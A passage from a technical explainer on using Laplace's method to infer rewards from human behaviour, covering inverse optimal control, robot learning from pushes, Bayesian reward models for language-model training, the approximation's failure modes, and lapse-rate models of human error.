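Levine and Koltun reduce the computation by linearising the dynamics. Near the demonstration, they treat the change in each state as a fixed matrix times the change in the previous state, plus another fixed matrix times the change in the latest action. Because the reward at each step depends only on that step's state and action, the steps are now linked only through products of these matrices. The program can then solve for H⁻¹g in two sweeps along the path, one in each direction, in time proportional to the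 path's length. The approximation drops the curvature of the dynamics but keeps that of the reward. In their tests, a direct version that kept both gave similar results.

The logarithm in the formula requires the demonstration to be near a peak, but an early guess at θ may put it in a valley. Levine and Koltun therefore add an artificial feature that curves downwards equally in every direction. They double its weight until every demonstration is near a peak, then gradually reduce it to zero while fitting the weights of the real features.

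Levine and Koltun's first experiment used a simulated traveller on a plane with a rewarding centre and four pits. Some demonstrations were the best possible paths, and others were only locally optimal, meaning that small changes could not improve them. They judged each learned reward by planning with it from 32 new starting points and measuring how much true reward the resulting paths lost. Their method converged to the right policy from both types of demonstration. Ziebart and colleagues' maximum entropy method did not when the paths were only locally optimal. That method also had to divide the plane into a grid, which added errors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of assuming global optimality.

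With a simulated robot arm, adding joints had little effect on the quality of the learned reward, but the grid-based method became impractical beyond two joints. Levine and Koltun also tested a version that replaces the weighted sum with a Gaussian process. Only this version could learn the reward when given just the position of the arm's tip.

They then used the Gaussian process version to learn three driving styles from people using a simulator. The table compares paths planned using the learned rewards with human drives that were not used for training. "Close" means within two car lengths.

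| Style | Speed in km/h: learned, human | Seconds close behind: learned, human | Seconds close in front: learned, human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 158.1, 158.2 | 3.5, 3.5 | 12.5, 16.7 |
| Evasive | 150.1, 149.5 | 7.2, 4.5 | 3.7, 2.8 |
| Tailgating | 97.5, 115.3 | 111.0, 99.5 | 0.0, 7.0 |

The three styles are easy to tell apart in the learned behaviour, though the learned tailgater is 15% slower than the human one. Nobody knows the drivers' true rewards, so the test only measures imitation.

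The method requires features with smooth derivatives, and in its original form it covers one person whose actions have deterministic results. In *Diversity in Action*, Muench, Oliehoek and Gavrila (2020) extended it to two people who react to each other, such as a driver and a pedestrian. Earlier applications to traffic treated everyone else as an obstacle on a fixed course. Muench and colleagues gave each person a separate reward and a Gaussian policy near the observed paths, which noticeably changed the inferred rewards in their simulations.

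### Learning from a push

*Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) uses a simpler version to let a robot learn while someone is pushing it. For example, a person might push down a robot arm that is carrying a cup too high above a table. As in Jeon and colleagues' account of corrections, the robot interprets the push as a smoothly bent version, ξ_H, of its planned trajectory, ξ_R.

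It is convenient here to let θ weight costs, such as height above the table, so that the robot tries to make θ · Φ(ξ) small. Φ(ξ) lists the feature totals along a trajectory. The model assumes that the person wants a low cost but also wants to avoid effort:

p(ξ_H | ξ_R, θ) = exp(−θ · Φ(ξ_H) − λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖²) / ∫ exp(−θ · Φ(ξ) − λ‖ξ − ξ_R‖²) dξ.

Bajcsy and colleagues apply Laplace's method to the integral, centred on the current plan ξ_R. The effort term is zero there, so the height of the peak is exp(−θ · Φ(ξ_R)). They leave out the width, in effect assuming that it is the same for every θ. The likelihood is then proportional to

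exp(−θ · (Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)) − λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖²).

Write ΔΦ for the change in features, Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R). The prior is a Gaussian centred on the robot's current estimate θ̂, with variance α in every direction. Without the terms that don't depend on θ, the logarithm of the posterior is

−θ · ΔΦ − ‖θ − θ̂‖²/(2α).

Setting its gradient to zero gives −ΔΦ − (θ − θ̂)/α = 0, and so the update is

θ ← θ̂ − αΔΦ.

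If the current weight on height is 0.2 and the push lowers the height total by 0.5, the new weight is 0.25 with α = 0.1 and 0.7 with α = 1. The prior variance thus acts as a learning rate, because an observer who is unsure of the old estimate has more reason to change it. Bajcsy and colleagues write the same rule with a plus sign because their weights multiply rewards.

The posterior never gets narrower, however many pushes the robot receives. In the walker example, the partition function gave the log-likelihood its curvature, and each walk added more. Here, the approximation makes the log-likelihood linear in θ, so all the curvature comes from the prior and the posterior variance stays at α. The hundredth push therefore changes the weights as much as an identical first push would, and the robot keeps learning until the person stops pushing.

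*Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021), a fuller account of the method, describes the update as a search for weights that separate the corrected trajectory from the planned one as much as possible while staying close to the old estimate. It also shows that the same rule appears in coactive learning, in which a user repeatedly improves on a program's suggestion, and in an online form of maximum margin planning. Neither method starts from a probability model of the person, so the rule doesn't depend on every detail of the model used here. A push meant to lower a cup may also tilt it, so the paper includes a version that infers which feature the person most probably meant to change and updates only that feature's weight.

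Bajcsy and colleagues tested the original update with ten people, who had to make a robot arm keep a cup upright, near a table or away from a laptop. When the robot learned from pushes, people used significantly less force and spent less time correcting it than when it simply returned to its plan, and the arm did the tasks better. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the learning robot's understanding of what they wanted at 5.1 and the other robot's at 1.7, but they didn't find the learning robot any easier to predict. The experimenters had told participants what to want and had given the robot the relevant features, so the study shows that the update works when the model of the person's goals is right.

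*QuickLAP* (2025) adds speech, using a single MAP update to combine a person's push with their words. The robot treats the words as evidence of how the weights should shift, rather than as a statement of what the weights should be.

### Estimating β from wasted effort

Laplace's method can also estimate how efficiently someone pushed. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, assume that the person first decides how the features should change, then chooses a push that produces this change. Let u be the actual push, a list of k numbers, and let λ be the weight on effort. Among pushes with the same effect on the features, the cost θ · Φ is identical, so it cancels from the Boltzmann model. The probability of the push depends only on its effort:

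p(u | Φ, β) = exp(−βλ‖u‖²) / ∫ exp(−βλ‖ū‖²) dū,

where ū runs over the pushes with that effect.

Integrating over such a restricted set is awkward. Bobu and colleagues therefore integrate over all pushes and add a large penalty for changing the features by a different amount. The peak of the new integrand is at u\*, the smallest push that has the same effect as u. The penalty is zero there, and the exponent's Hessian is β times a fixed matrix, so its determinant contains a factor of βᵏ. Laplace's method then gives

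log p(u | Φ, β) ≈ −βλ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²) + (k/2) log β + constant.

The first part falls as β rises, because a reliable person would waste little effort. The second part rises, because a reliable person's pushes are concentrated near the best one. Setting the derivative to zero gives

−λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²) + k/(2β) = 0,

and therefore

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)).

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, had derived the same formula with λ equal to 1.

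Suppose a push has three components, λ = 1, and the robot's only feature is the height of the cup. Someone pushes down with a force of 3 and sideways with a force of 1. The most efficient push is a force of 3 straight down, so the wasted effort is (3² + 1²) − 3² = 1 and β̂ = 3/2 = 1.5. If the sideways force is 4, the wasted effort is 16 and β̂ is about 0.09. If there is no sideways force, the wasted effort is 0 and β̂ is infinite, which a prior on β would prevent.

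The formula slightly overcounts the directions in which the push can vary, because fixing the height leaves two, not three. Using two would give estimates of 1 and 0.06. This matters little in practice, since Bobu and colleagues interpret β̂ by comparing it with values calculated the same way from pushes whose purpose they knew.

The estimate doesn't require θ, so it is fast enough to use during a push. It also means something different from the β of a careless walker. The sideways push may have been clumsy, or the person may have been moving the cup away from something the robot has no feature for. Bobu and colleagues use a low β̂ as a warning that the robot may lack such a feature.

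### A Gaussian posterior over the weights

When the integral runs over θ, Laplace's method turns a single best estimate into a distribution. The posterior becomes a Gaussian centred on the MAP estimate, with a covariance matrix Σ equal to the inverse of −H, where H is now the Hessian of the log posterior. For Boltzmann choices between two options, with rewards that are weighted sums of features and a Gaussian prior of variance σ²,

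Σ⁻¹ = I/σ² + β² × Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) dᵢdᵢᵀ.

On the right, the sum runs over the observed choices, dᵢ is the difference in features between the two options, pᵢ is the probability the model assigns to the chosen one, and I is the identity matrix. Each choice reduces uncertainty only in the direction of dᵢ, and most when the options are almost equally good. The standard deviation of w is 1.15 after the first quiet walk and 0.77 after the tenth. Further quiet walks on the same two routes would add less and less curvature, because at higher values of w the model is nearly certain which route will be chosen.

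To train a language model, people often compare two responses to a prompt, and a neural network called a reward model learns to give the preferred response a higher score. Researchers in this area call the two-option Boltzmann formula the Bradley–Terry model. Here θ is the vector of the network's parameters, which have no individual meaning, so the useful result is the uncertainty in the scores.

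Laplace's method is hard to apply to a whole neural network because the Hessian is so large. Even a network with 70 million parameters, which is small by current standards, has a Hessian with about 5 × 10¹⁵ entries. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, therefore apply the method only to the last layer, which has about 512 parameters, and treat the rest of the network as certain. The Hessian then has about 262,000 entries, few enough to calculate exactly.

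Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, include parameters throughout the network by using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA leaves the original weight matrices fixed and adds to each a product of two much smaller matrices, which are the only part that changes in training. Laplace-LoRA fits a Gaussian to the entries of the small matrices. To find the variance of a response's score, it treats the score as linear in those entries near the MAP estimate, which gives

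variance = ∇rᵀ Σ ∇r,

where ∇r lists how much the score changes with each parameter. The variance is large if the score depends on combinations of parameters that the training comparisons did little to determine, as often happens with responses unlike those in the training data.

This helps with reward overoptimisation. A program that generates many responses and keeps the one with the highest score tends to pick responses that the reward model overrates. Yang and colleagues show a response that degenerates into repeating "quality and quality". Their reward model scored it at 7.1, while a larger model standing in for human judgement scored it at −0.9. Subtracting a multiple of the variance, or of its square root, from each score makes such responses less likely to be chosen.

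Yang and colleagues tested the penalty with up to 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Without it, the chosen responses eventually got worse by the larger model's standard as the number of candidates grew. The penalty reduced this problem considerably. Averaging several reward models also helped, and combining the two methods worked best. The larger model supplied both the training labels and the final judgements, so the experiment did not include the inconsistency of real people's judgements.

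*RewardUQ* (2026), a later comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, says the most common approach is an ensemble, which measures how much several separately trained models disagree. It describes Laplace's method as an alternative that usually covers only the last layer or a LoRA adapter. The comparison found that a reward model's size and starting network mattered most. According to *RewardUQ*, most earlier studies would have done better to start from networks already tuned for reward modelling. Yang and colleagues' reward model had 70 million parameters and started from a general-purpose network, so a better starting point might have helped it more than any choice of uncertainty method. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) builds on Laplace-LoRA's aims but takes a variational approach, in which the model infers a distribution over rewards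 from a few examples supplied at the time of use.

The Gaussian posterior can also guide which comparisons to request. Cercola and colleagues sample from it to choose a promising response, then choose a rival by weighing its strength against the model's uncertainty about which would win. In tests with a mathematical function in place of a person's preferences, giving these two factors equal weight worked best. With two unknowns, the method ended with 44% less error on average than one based on a Gaussian process, though over only five runs. With ten unknowns, the Gaussian process method ran out of memory after 650 comparisons because its matrices grow with every comparison, whereas the last layer's Hessian stays the same size.

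*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) includes, among the methods it compares, a version of Laplace's method that covers the whole reward model and approximates the full curvature. It sets the prior precision, the inverse of the variance, to 1,000, which gives each parameter a prior standard deviation of about 0.03. When a network has many more parameters than there are preference comparisons, the data add no curvature in most directions, so the prior precision largely determines how uncertain the model appears to be.

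Gaussian processes remain practical when there are few options. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026) uses one to match people with language models that suit them, and applies Laplace's method to the scores of the available models. The probability that a user prefers model A to model B is then

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(2ω² + Σ_AA + Σ_BB − 2Σ_AB)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, μ is a model's estimated score, Σ is the covariance of the scores and ω is the noise in the user's judgement. If the scores differ by 1 and 2ω² is also 1, the probability is 0.84 when the scores are certain, but 0.69 when their difference has a variance of 3. Uncertainty shared by both models cancels through Σ_AB, so the program can be unsure how much a user likes either model and still be confident about which one they prefer.

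## When does Laplace's method give wrong answers?

Suppose a walker chooses five times between a quiet route and a busy route of the same length, and takes the quiet one every time. With β = 1, each choice has probability 1/(1 + exp(−w)). Let w now be negative for someone who enjoys noise, and give it a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 4. Apart from a constant, the log posterior is

f(w) = −w²/8 − 5 log(1 + exp(−w)).

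The posterior peaks at w = 2.13, where the curvature is 0.73, so Laplace's method gives a standard deviation of 1.17. Numerical integration can give the exact answers because there is only one unknown.

| | Laplace's method | Exact |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of w | 2.13 | 2.45 |
| Standard deviation | 1.17 | 1.24 |
| Probability that w is below 0 | 0.035 | 0.011 |
| Probability that w is above 5 | 0.007 | 0.031 |
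| p(D) | 0.190 | 0.194 |

Laplace's estimate of p(D) is only 2% too low, but its tail probabilities are wrong by factors of three and four. An observer who uses it will overestimate the chance that the walker enjoys noise and underestimate the chance that they would go 5 km out of their way to avoid it. Risk measures such as value-at-risk depend on these tails.

Both errors occur because the posterior is skewed. The five choices together have a probability of 0.03 if w = 0, 0.57 at the peak and 0.97 if w = 5. They are strong evidence against negative values but barely distinguish one large value from another, so only the prior makes the posterior fall at large w. The curvature of the negative log posterior is 1.5 at w = 0 and 0.28 at w = 5, but Laplace's method uses its value at the peak, 0.73, everywhere.

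### Correcting for skew

Pozza, Durante and Szabo (2024), in *Skew-symmetric approximations of posterior distributions*, propose a correction that needs no further optimisation. Let q be the Laplace Gaussian, m its centre, and g(w) the prior times the likelihood. The corrected density is

2 × q(w) × g(w) / (g(w) + g(2m − w)).

The point 2m − w is the mirror image of w on the other side of the peak. The correction keeps the total density that the Gaussian gives to each mirrored pair, but splits it between the two points in proportion to their true posterior densities. The unknown p(D) cancels from the ratio of those densities. Pozza and colleagues prove that, for any amount of data, the corrected approximation is at least as accurate as the original Gaussian by several standard measures, including Kullback–Leibler divergence.

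For the walker, g is 13 times higher at 5 than at its mirror image, −0.74. The correction therefore multiplies the Gaussian by 1.86 at 5 and by 0.14 at −0.74. The probability that w is negative becomes 0.010, close to the exact 0.011. The probability that w is above 5 rises only to 0.014, less than half the exact figure, because the multiplier cannot exceed 2 and matching the exact figure would require a multiplier above 4.

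Laplace's method can also be inaccurate on real data when the posterior is skewed. *Expectation-Propagation for Bayesian Empirical Likelihood Inference* (2025) relates launch temperature to component damage on 23 space-shuttle flights, using the same S-shaped curve as a two-option Boltzmann choice. Laplace's method and variational inference both performed poorly. Expectation propagation, which fits a Gaussian by matching means and variances one piece of the posterior at a time, did better, especially after a skew correction. It reached the required accuracy in 8.1 seconds, compared with 28.5 for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The likelihood was less restrictive than the Boltzmann model, so the errors may differ in size for reward inference.

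*Laplace and skew-Laplace approximations for Dirichlet process mixture posterior density* (2026) adopts Pozza and colleagues' correction for mixture models because the theory supporting Laplace's method mostly concerns very large datasets, while real posteriors are often skewed or heavy-tailed.

An analyst who only needs p(D) might prefer a guaranteed bound to an accurate estimate. *Generalized Hierarchical Bayesian Segmentation with Irregular Designs, Multi-Sequence Hierarchies, and Grouped/Latent-Group Designs* (2026) stresses that Laplace's formula gives no bound on its error, and describes an alternative by Jaakkola and Jordan that replaces each S-shaped likelihood with a Gaussian-shaped curve that never rises above it, so the integral can't come out too high. In the walker example, Laplace's method is much more accurate than this alternative, whose best bound on p(D) is 0.151, which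 is 22% too low, and whose matching Gaussian has a standard deviation of only 0.95.

### Several peaks

Laplace's method fits a Gaussian at one peak of the posterior and leaves out the others, and the highest peak may not hold the most probability. Suppose a posterior has two Gaussian peaks, one half as high as the other but four times as wide. The lower peak has twice the area, so the MAP estimate is at the peak that holds only a third of the probability.

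For Boltzmann choices between options whose rewards are weighted sums of features, the log-likelihood is concave in the weights, so with a Gaussian prior the posterior has exactly one peak. A single peak isn't guaranteed under the action-level model, because its Q-values contain a maximum over later actions, or when the reward is a neural network.

Starting the optimiser from many different points can reveal whether there are several peaks. If it finds several, the analyst can fit a Gaussian at each and weight it by height times width, using Laplace's formula for the area. This mixture works well when the peaks are far apart, but counts some probability twice when they overlap. Some extra peaks can be ignored. For example, swapping two hidden units in a neural network moves θ to another peak but leaves every reward unchanged, so the analyst needs to find only one of these copies.

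### Flat directions

If the data cannot distinguish between parameter values along some direction, the log-likelihood has no curvature in that direction. Its Hessian is then singular (it has no inverse), and the Gaussian's variance in that direction is infinite. A Gaussian prior adds curvature and makes the variance finite, but its value then comes from the prior. The observer can detect this by comparing the posterior variance with the prior variance in each direction, since the two are equal where the observer has learned nothing from the data.

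Laplace's method does even worse when the flat direction is curved, as it often is. On the original two routes, choices depend only on β(w − 1), so if this product is 1, w = 2 and β = 1 fit the data as well as w = 3 and β = 0.5. A Gaussian centred on the first pair can stretch only along a straight line, which reaches β = 0 at w = 3. The approximation therefore treats random choice as a good explanation of the data.

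Changing the parameters can straighten the ridge. If the observer knows that w is above 1, the unknowns can be log β and log(w − 1), and the ridge becomes the line where they add up to zero. The ridge is still flat, so the analyst also needs a prior or more varied routes. Bobu and colleagues fix the length of θ at 1, which confines its three weights to a sphere. A Gaussian over the three weights would put almost all its probability off that sphere, so anyone using Laplace's method with this convention should fit the Gaussian over two angles instead.

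### Limits on the weights

Suppose the observer knows that w cannot be negative, but the walker takes the busy route four times out of five. The posterior is then highest at the boundary, w = 0, where it has a downward slope of 1.5. Laplace's method assumes zero slope at the peak.

| Approximation | Mean of w | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Gaussian centred at 0, ignoring the slope | 0 | 0.82 |
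| Gaussian that keeps the slope, cut off at 0 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Gaussian in log w | 0.67 | 0.72 |

The naive version of Laplace's method puts half its probability on negative weights, which are impossible. Keeping the slope of the log posterior at zero and cutting the Gaussian off there gives almost the right answer. Fitting a Gaussian to log w, a popular way of keeping a weight w positive, does much worse here because the exact posterior is highest at w = 0, where the fitted density must be zero. A change of parameters is therefore worth checking before using it.

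Pozza and colleagues' correction handles some limits automatically. If a point is impossible but its mirror image is possible, the correction moves all of the pair's probability to the possible one. If both are impossible, it leaves their probabilities under the Gaussian unchanged.

### Demonstrations in a valley

The remaining failures involve integrals over behaviour. Laplace's formula for the likelihood of a demonstration contains log|−H|, which is undefined if the demonstration lies in a valley of the total reward that makes the determinant |−H| negative.

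A positive determinant does not prove that the demonstration is near a peak, because two upward curvatures multiply to a positive number. Take a demonstration with two actions, a slope of 2 in the first, and upward curvatures of 1 and 4. The formula gives

½ × 2²/1 + ½ log 4 − log 2π = 0.86.

If both curvatures point downwards instead, the first term changes sign and the log-likelihood is −3.14. The formula therefore gives the valley a higher score, and an optimiser may move towards it. Checking that every eigenvalue of −H is positive, not just the determinant, avoids this.

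Levine and Koltun use their temporary extra feature to meet this stricter condition. They found that removing it too quickly made the Hessians nearly singular and the calculation unstable. Their program therefore solves a series of problems that penalize the feature's weight, and makes the penalty ten times stronger whenever the weight fails to shrink.

The final reward estimate still has to place every demonstration near a peak, which the true reward may not do. Levine and Koltun's simulated tasks used features shaped like Gaussian bumps, which curve upwards more than one standard deviation from the centre. If such a bump were the only reward and a person stopped 1.5 standard deviations away, Laplace's method could not evaluate the correct reward, whereas the exact likelihood would just be lower than at the centre.

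### Attractive options far away

In the earlier example, a walker whose favourite resting place is at 3 km stops at 3.2 km, and with c = 25 the log-likelihood is 0.19. Another candidate reward adds a second resting place at 8 km, which is just as sharply defined, but its peak reward is 2 higher. The second place contributes e² ≈ 7.4 times as much to the partition function as the first, so the exact log-likelihood falls to −1.94. Laplace's method still gives 0.19, however good the second place is.

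This is an error only if the walker knew about the second place and could have chosen it. Levine and Koltun assume that people improve their behaviour locally instead of comparing all possible plans, which would make the local calculation reasonable. Muench and colleagues also say their two-person version is most accurate near the observed paths. But Huang, Wu and Lv (2020), in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that the assumption of local improvement holds on real roads, where drivers choose between staying in their lane and changing lanes.

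In *Energy-Based Continuous Inverse Optimal Control*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2019) compared Levine and Koltun's method with one that samples whole trajectories from the current model. They used each learned reward to predict cars' positions on two sets of motorway recordings. The table gives the root-mean-square error in metres.

| Method | Busy traffic, after 4 s | Curved road, after 3 s |
|---|---|---|
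| Constant velocity | 4.92 | 1.02 |
| Laplace's method | 4.53 | 0.99 |
| One optimised trajectory | 1.87 | 0.79 |
| Sampled trajectories | 1.86 | 0.64 |

Xu and colleagues attribute the poor result to the inaccuracy of Laplace's method with complex costs. The method in the third row replaces the average over sampled trajectories with the single best trajectory under the current weights, and so ignores the spread of behaviour. It did as well as sampling in busy traffic, so most of the gain there seems to come from considering trajectories that the model rates highly, instead of only those near what the driver did. Xu and colleagues implemented all of these methods themselves, so differences in tuning may also have contributed. Training took about one minute per pass through the data with Laplace's method and three with sampling.

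Huang and colleagues' experiment illustrates how missing alternatives can harm a fit. They approximated the partition function with a list of lane changes and speeds, and predicted how other cars would react to each. When they instead kept the other cars on their recorded courses, some lane changes seemed to end in crashes that real drivers would have prevented by braking, so these options contributed little to the partition function. For a reward shared by all drivers, the training error fell from 2.23 to 2.16 metres, but the error in new situations rose from 2.68 to 3.17 metres. They suggest that a biased partition function is the likely cause. Leaving out alternatives makes the observed choice look more probable, so a good fit to the training data is a poor test for this problem.

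Importance weighting can bring distant options back in. Kurzer, Bitzer and Zöllner (2022), in *Learning Reward Models for Cooperative Trajectory Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the partition function as the average of

exp(reward of τ) / ρ(τ)

over sampled trajectories τ, where ρ(τ) is the probability that their planner would produce τ. They run the planner again whenever the weights change, so the samples include what the current reward makes attractive. Their demonstrations came from the same planner, which makes it unusually likely that the samples covered the right alternatives.

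Laplace's method can also guide sampling. *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory* considers a control problem in which barriers eliminate most random trajectories. An importance sampler that started from the Laplace solution and used 100 trajectories per point was more accurate than both the Laplace solution alone and ordinary sampling with 100,000 trajectories per point. The Laplace solution was already quite good, especially since adding a constant to the cost it calculates doesn't change the best action. Similarly, in reward inference, an error in the log partition function distorts the posterior only if the error varies with θ.

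### Corrections to a plan

The rule for learning from pushes centres its approximation on the robot's current plan. That plan is a good centre for the current estimate θ̂, but a person with other weights would prefer a different trajectory.

To see the effect, let x be the height of a cup relative to some reference level. Its cost is θx + ½x², and the robot estimates θ at 0.2, so it plans x = −0.2. Someone then pushes the cup down by a further 0.5, with an effort cost of half the square of the distance. Take β = 1 and write δ for θ − θ̂. Apart from a constant, the exact log-likelihood of the push is

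0.5δ − δ²/4.

Bajcsy and colleagues used an approximation that gives 0.5δ, and Bobu and colleagues used it again. It has the right slope at the current estimate but lacks the term that makes very large weights improbable. Such weights should be improbable because a push of only 0.5 would be surprisingly small if the person put a very large weight on height.

| Prior variance α | New weight, approximate | New weight, exact |
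|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 50.2 | 1.18 |

The approximation is safe when the prior allows only small steps, but useless when the prior is broad. Restoring the slope term from Levine and Koltun's formula gives the exact answer here because every cost is quadratic. This correction uses the gradient and Hessian of the cost at the current plan for each θ, without computing a new plan.

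The estimate of β from a push has a different problem, since β̂ is infinite when the person wastes no effort. Better integration would not help, because a single perfect push is compatible with any amount of reliability above some level. With a prior proportional to exp(−ρβ), the estimate becomes

β̂ = k / (2(λ × wasted effort + ρ)).

For a push with three components, λ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, β̂ is now 3 for a perfect push and 1 for a push that wastes one unit of effort. Pooling several pushes also works if at least one wastes some effort. A negative β̂ means the program has failed to find the most efficient push, since nobody can use less effort than the minimum.

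### When more data helps

Laplace's method becomes accurate when the data identify every parameter, the true values are not at the limit of their allowed range, the model is correct and there are many informative observations for each parameter. This is because the first term the method omits is cubic in the distance from the peak, and it shrinks as observations accumulate. With n observations, the second and third derivatives of the log posterior grow in proportion to n, while the posterior standard deviation shrinks as 1/√n. The cubic term at one standard deviation from the peak is therefore proportional to n × (1/√n)³ = 1/√n. Pozza and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, their correction makes the error shrink faster by at least another factor of √n.

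In the walker example, the cubic term changes the log posterior after five walks by 0.10 at one standard deviation from the peak. The change is only 0.02 if the walker takes the quiet route on 447 of 500 walks, but 0.11 if the walker takes it on all 187 of 187 walks. Unanimous choices add little curvature, so watching the walker choose when the quiet route is longer would improve the approximation more than watching further walks on the same routes.

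Laplace's method can also be inaccurate when there are many unknowns. In a Gaussian with d dimensions, a typical point is about √d standard deviations from the centre, which is about 23 for a reward model's last layer with 512 weights. The quadratic approximation to the log posterior has to hold that far out. *Finite sample expansions and risk bounds in high-dimensional SLS models* (2024) bounds the error only if there is enough curvature to confine the Gaussian to a small region around the peak. If the prior is Gaussian, directions that the data don't constrain cause less trouble than their number suggests, because the log posterior is exactly quadratic along them.

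More data does not fix the structural failures. A flat direction stays flat because the curvature is zero for each demonstration and so zero in total. If the true weight is zero and cannot be negative, the boundary at zero still cuts through the posterior as the posterior narrows. Two explanations that fit equally well still produce two peaks. Ignoring the second resting place adds 2.13 to the log-likelihood for each demonstration, so after 100 demonstrations the error is 213, and the observer is much more confident in a worse answer.

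### Checking the approximation

A quick check is to evaluate the exact log posterior two standard deviations from the peak in each direction. For a Gaussian, it falls by 2 on both sides. In the five-choice example, it falls by 2.9 on the left and 1.4 on the right, so the posterior is skewed to the right. The check also detects limits and curved ridges. It cannot detect another peak beyond the points evaluated, or a wrong partition function that is also used to calculate the posterior. With only one unknown, *Generalized Hierarchical Bayesian Segmentation* recommends switching to numerical integration if the optimiser fails to converge or the curvature is not finite.

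If the check fails, the analyst can draw samples from the Laplace Gaussian and weight each by the exact posterior divided by the Gaussian density. Pozza and colleagues found that their skewed version gave many more effective samples than the plain Gaussian. Both can fail when the posterior has longer tails than the Gaussian. In the walker example, the right tail falls as slowly as the prior, whose variance is 4, while the Gaussian's variance is only 1.38. The weights then have infinite variance, so a single extreme sample can dominate the result. Doubling the Gaussian's standard deviation before sampling fixes this. The skew correction does not, because it at most doubles the density in the tail.

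A more demanding test is to compare Laplace's approximation with a long run of Markov chain Monte Carlo on a smaller version of the problem, which can reveal peaks that nobody thought to look for. The comparison should cover tail probabilities and the decisions based on them, as well as the mean. The chains should not all start at the MAP estimate, because they may then miss the same peaks as the Gaussian fitted there.

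## What is done with behaviour that no candidate reward explains?

Even an exact posterior only compares the candidate rewards with each other, and it can strongly favour one of them when all of them are wrong. Suppose that one evening the walker takes a third way home, 4 km long and as noisy as the busy route. This route is worse than the busy route by 2 whatever the value of w, so neither candidate reward explains the choice.

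With β = 1, this choice has a probability of 0.078 if w = 0.5 and 0.035 if w = 2, so the probability of w = 2 falls from 0.5 to 0.31. With β = 5, it falls to 0.007. The detour's reward is below the best route's by 2 if w = 0.5 and by 3 if w = 2, and the Boltzmann model gives more weight to the reward under which the mistake is smaller. With β = 5, the observer becomes almost certain that the walker doesn't much mind noise, though the walker may have been visiting a friend.

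The walker could also have missed a turning, wanted some exercise that day, or lent their phone to someone else. An observer should ignore a missed turning, but add a regular visit to a friend to the model as a new feature, and use a separate set of weights for a different person or mood.

### A mistake or a hidden reason

Econometric models of choice mostly treat the random errors in McFadden's derivation as the effect of factors the analyst has not measured. A commuter who drives when the model assigns the train higher utility presumably has a reason, such as a heavy bag, and the error term covers all such reasons. Reward learning usually treats the same term as human error. For instance, *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) calls β a "suboptimality constant".

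The two views can lead to opposite advice. In the original two-route example with w = 2 and β = 1, the walker takes the busy route 27% of the time. Suppose a guide could insist on the quiet route every day.

| Why the walker sometimes takes the busy route | Average reward when the walker chooses | Average reward when the guide insists |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | −3.27 | −3 |
| Hidden reasons | −2.69 | −3 |

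If the busy walks are mistakes, the walker averages 0.73 × (−3) + 0.27 × (−4) = −3.27, and the guide's rule is an improvement. If the walker has reasons for them, each route has a hidden extra reward that varies daily and averages zero, and the walker takes the busy route only when its extra reward makes up for the noise. The walker then averages log(e⁻³ + e⁻⁴) = −2.69, and the guide's rule makes the walker worse off.

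If the hidden extras are independent from one day to the next, no record of walks can show which view is right. But real reasons often last longer than a day. A walker with a friend on the third road will probably go back there, while someone who missed a turning is unlikely to miss it every week. Watching the same choice several times therefore helps, although a repeated departure could also come from a systematic bias.

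### A fixed chance of a random choice

The simplest approach is to set β low enough that no single choice affects the inference much. But a low β also implies that the walker often makes small mistakes, which may be false. Someone can be very consistent on most days and do something inexplicable once a month.

A lapse rate allows for this. With some small probability the person chooses completely at random, and otherwise they follow the Boltzmann model. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained a reward model on people's comparisons of short video clips and assumed a 10% chance of a random answer. They reasoned that people keep making some errors even when one clip is far better than the other. The probability of preferring clip A is then

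0.9 × (Boltzmann probability of A) + 0.05.

The lapse rate keeps the probability of every answer between 0.05 and 0.95, so a single comparison changes the odds between two rewards by at most a factor of 19, whereas without the lapse rate the change has no limit.

In the walker's case, a 10% lapse rate adds 0.033 to the probability of each of the three routes. With β = 5, the detour now leaves the probability of w = 2 at 0.50, whereas without lapses it fell to 0.007. Allowing for lapses changes the inference little when the walker behaves normally. A single walk along the quiet route raises the probability of w = 2 to 0.90, compared with 0.93 without lapses.

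### A reliability for each action

A lapse rate applies equally to every choice. In *Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise* (2014), Zheng, Liu and Ni instead gave each recorded action its own reliability α, between 0 and 1, in place of β. They expected most actions to be reliable and a few to be very unreliable, so they wrote α as exp(−γ²) and gave γ a Laplace prior, whose sharp peak at zero favours α = 1 and whose long tails allow an occasional value near 0. (The prior is unrelated to Laplace's method, which they also use to choose where to sample γ.) If α could take only two values, one of them zero, the result would be a lapse model.

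Their program estimates the rewards and the reliabilities by expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two steps:

1. Hold the rewards fixed and estimate how reliable each action was.
2. Hold the reliabilities fixed and estimate the rewards again, so that unreliable actions have little influence.

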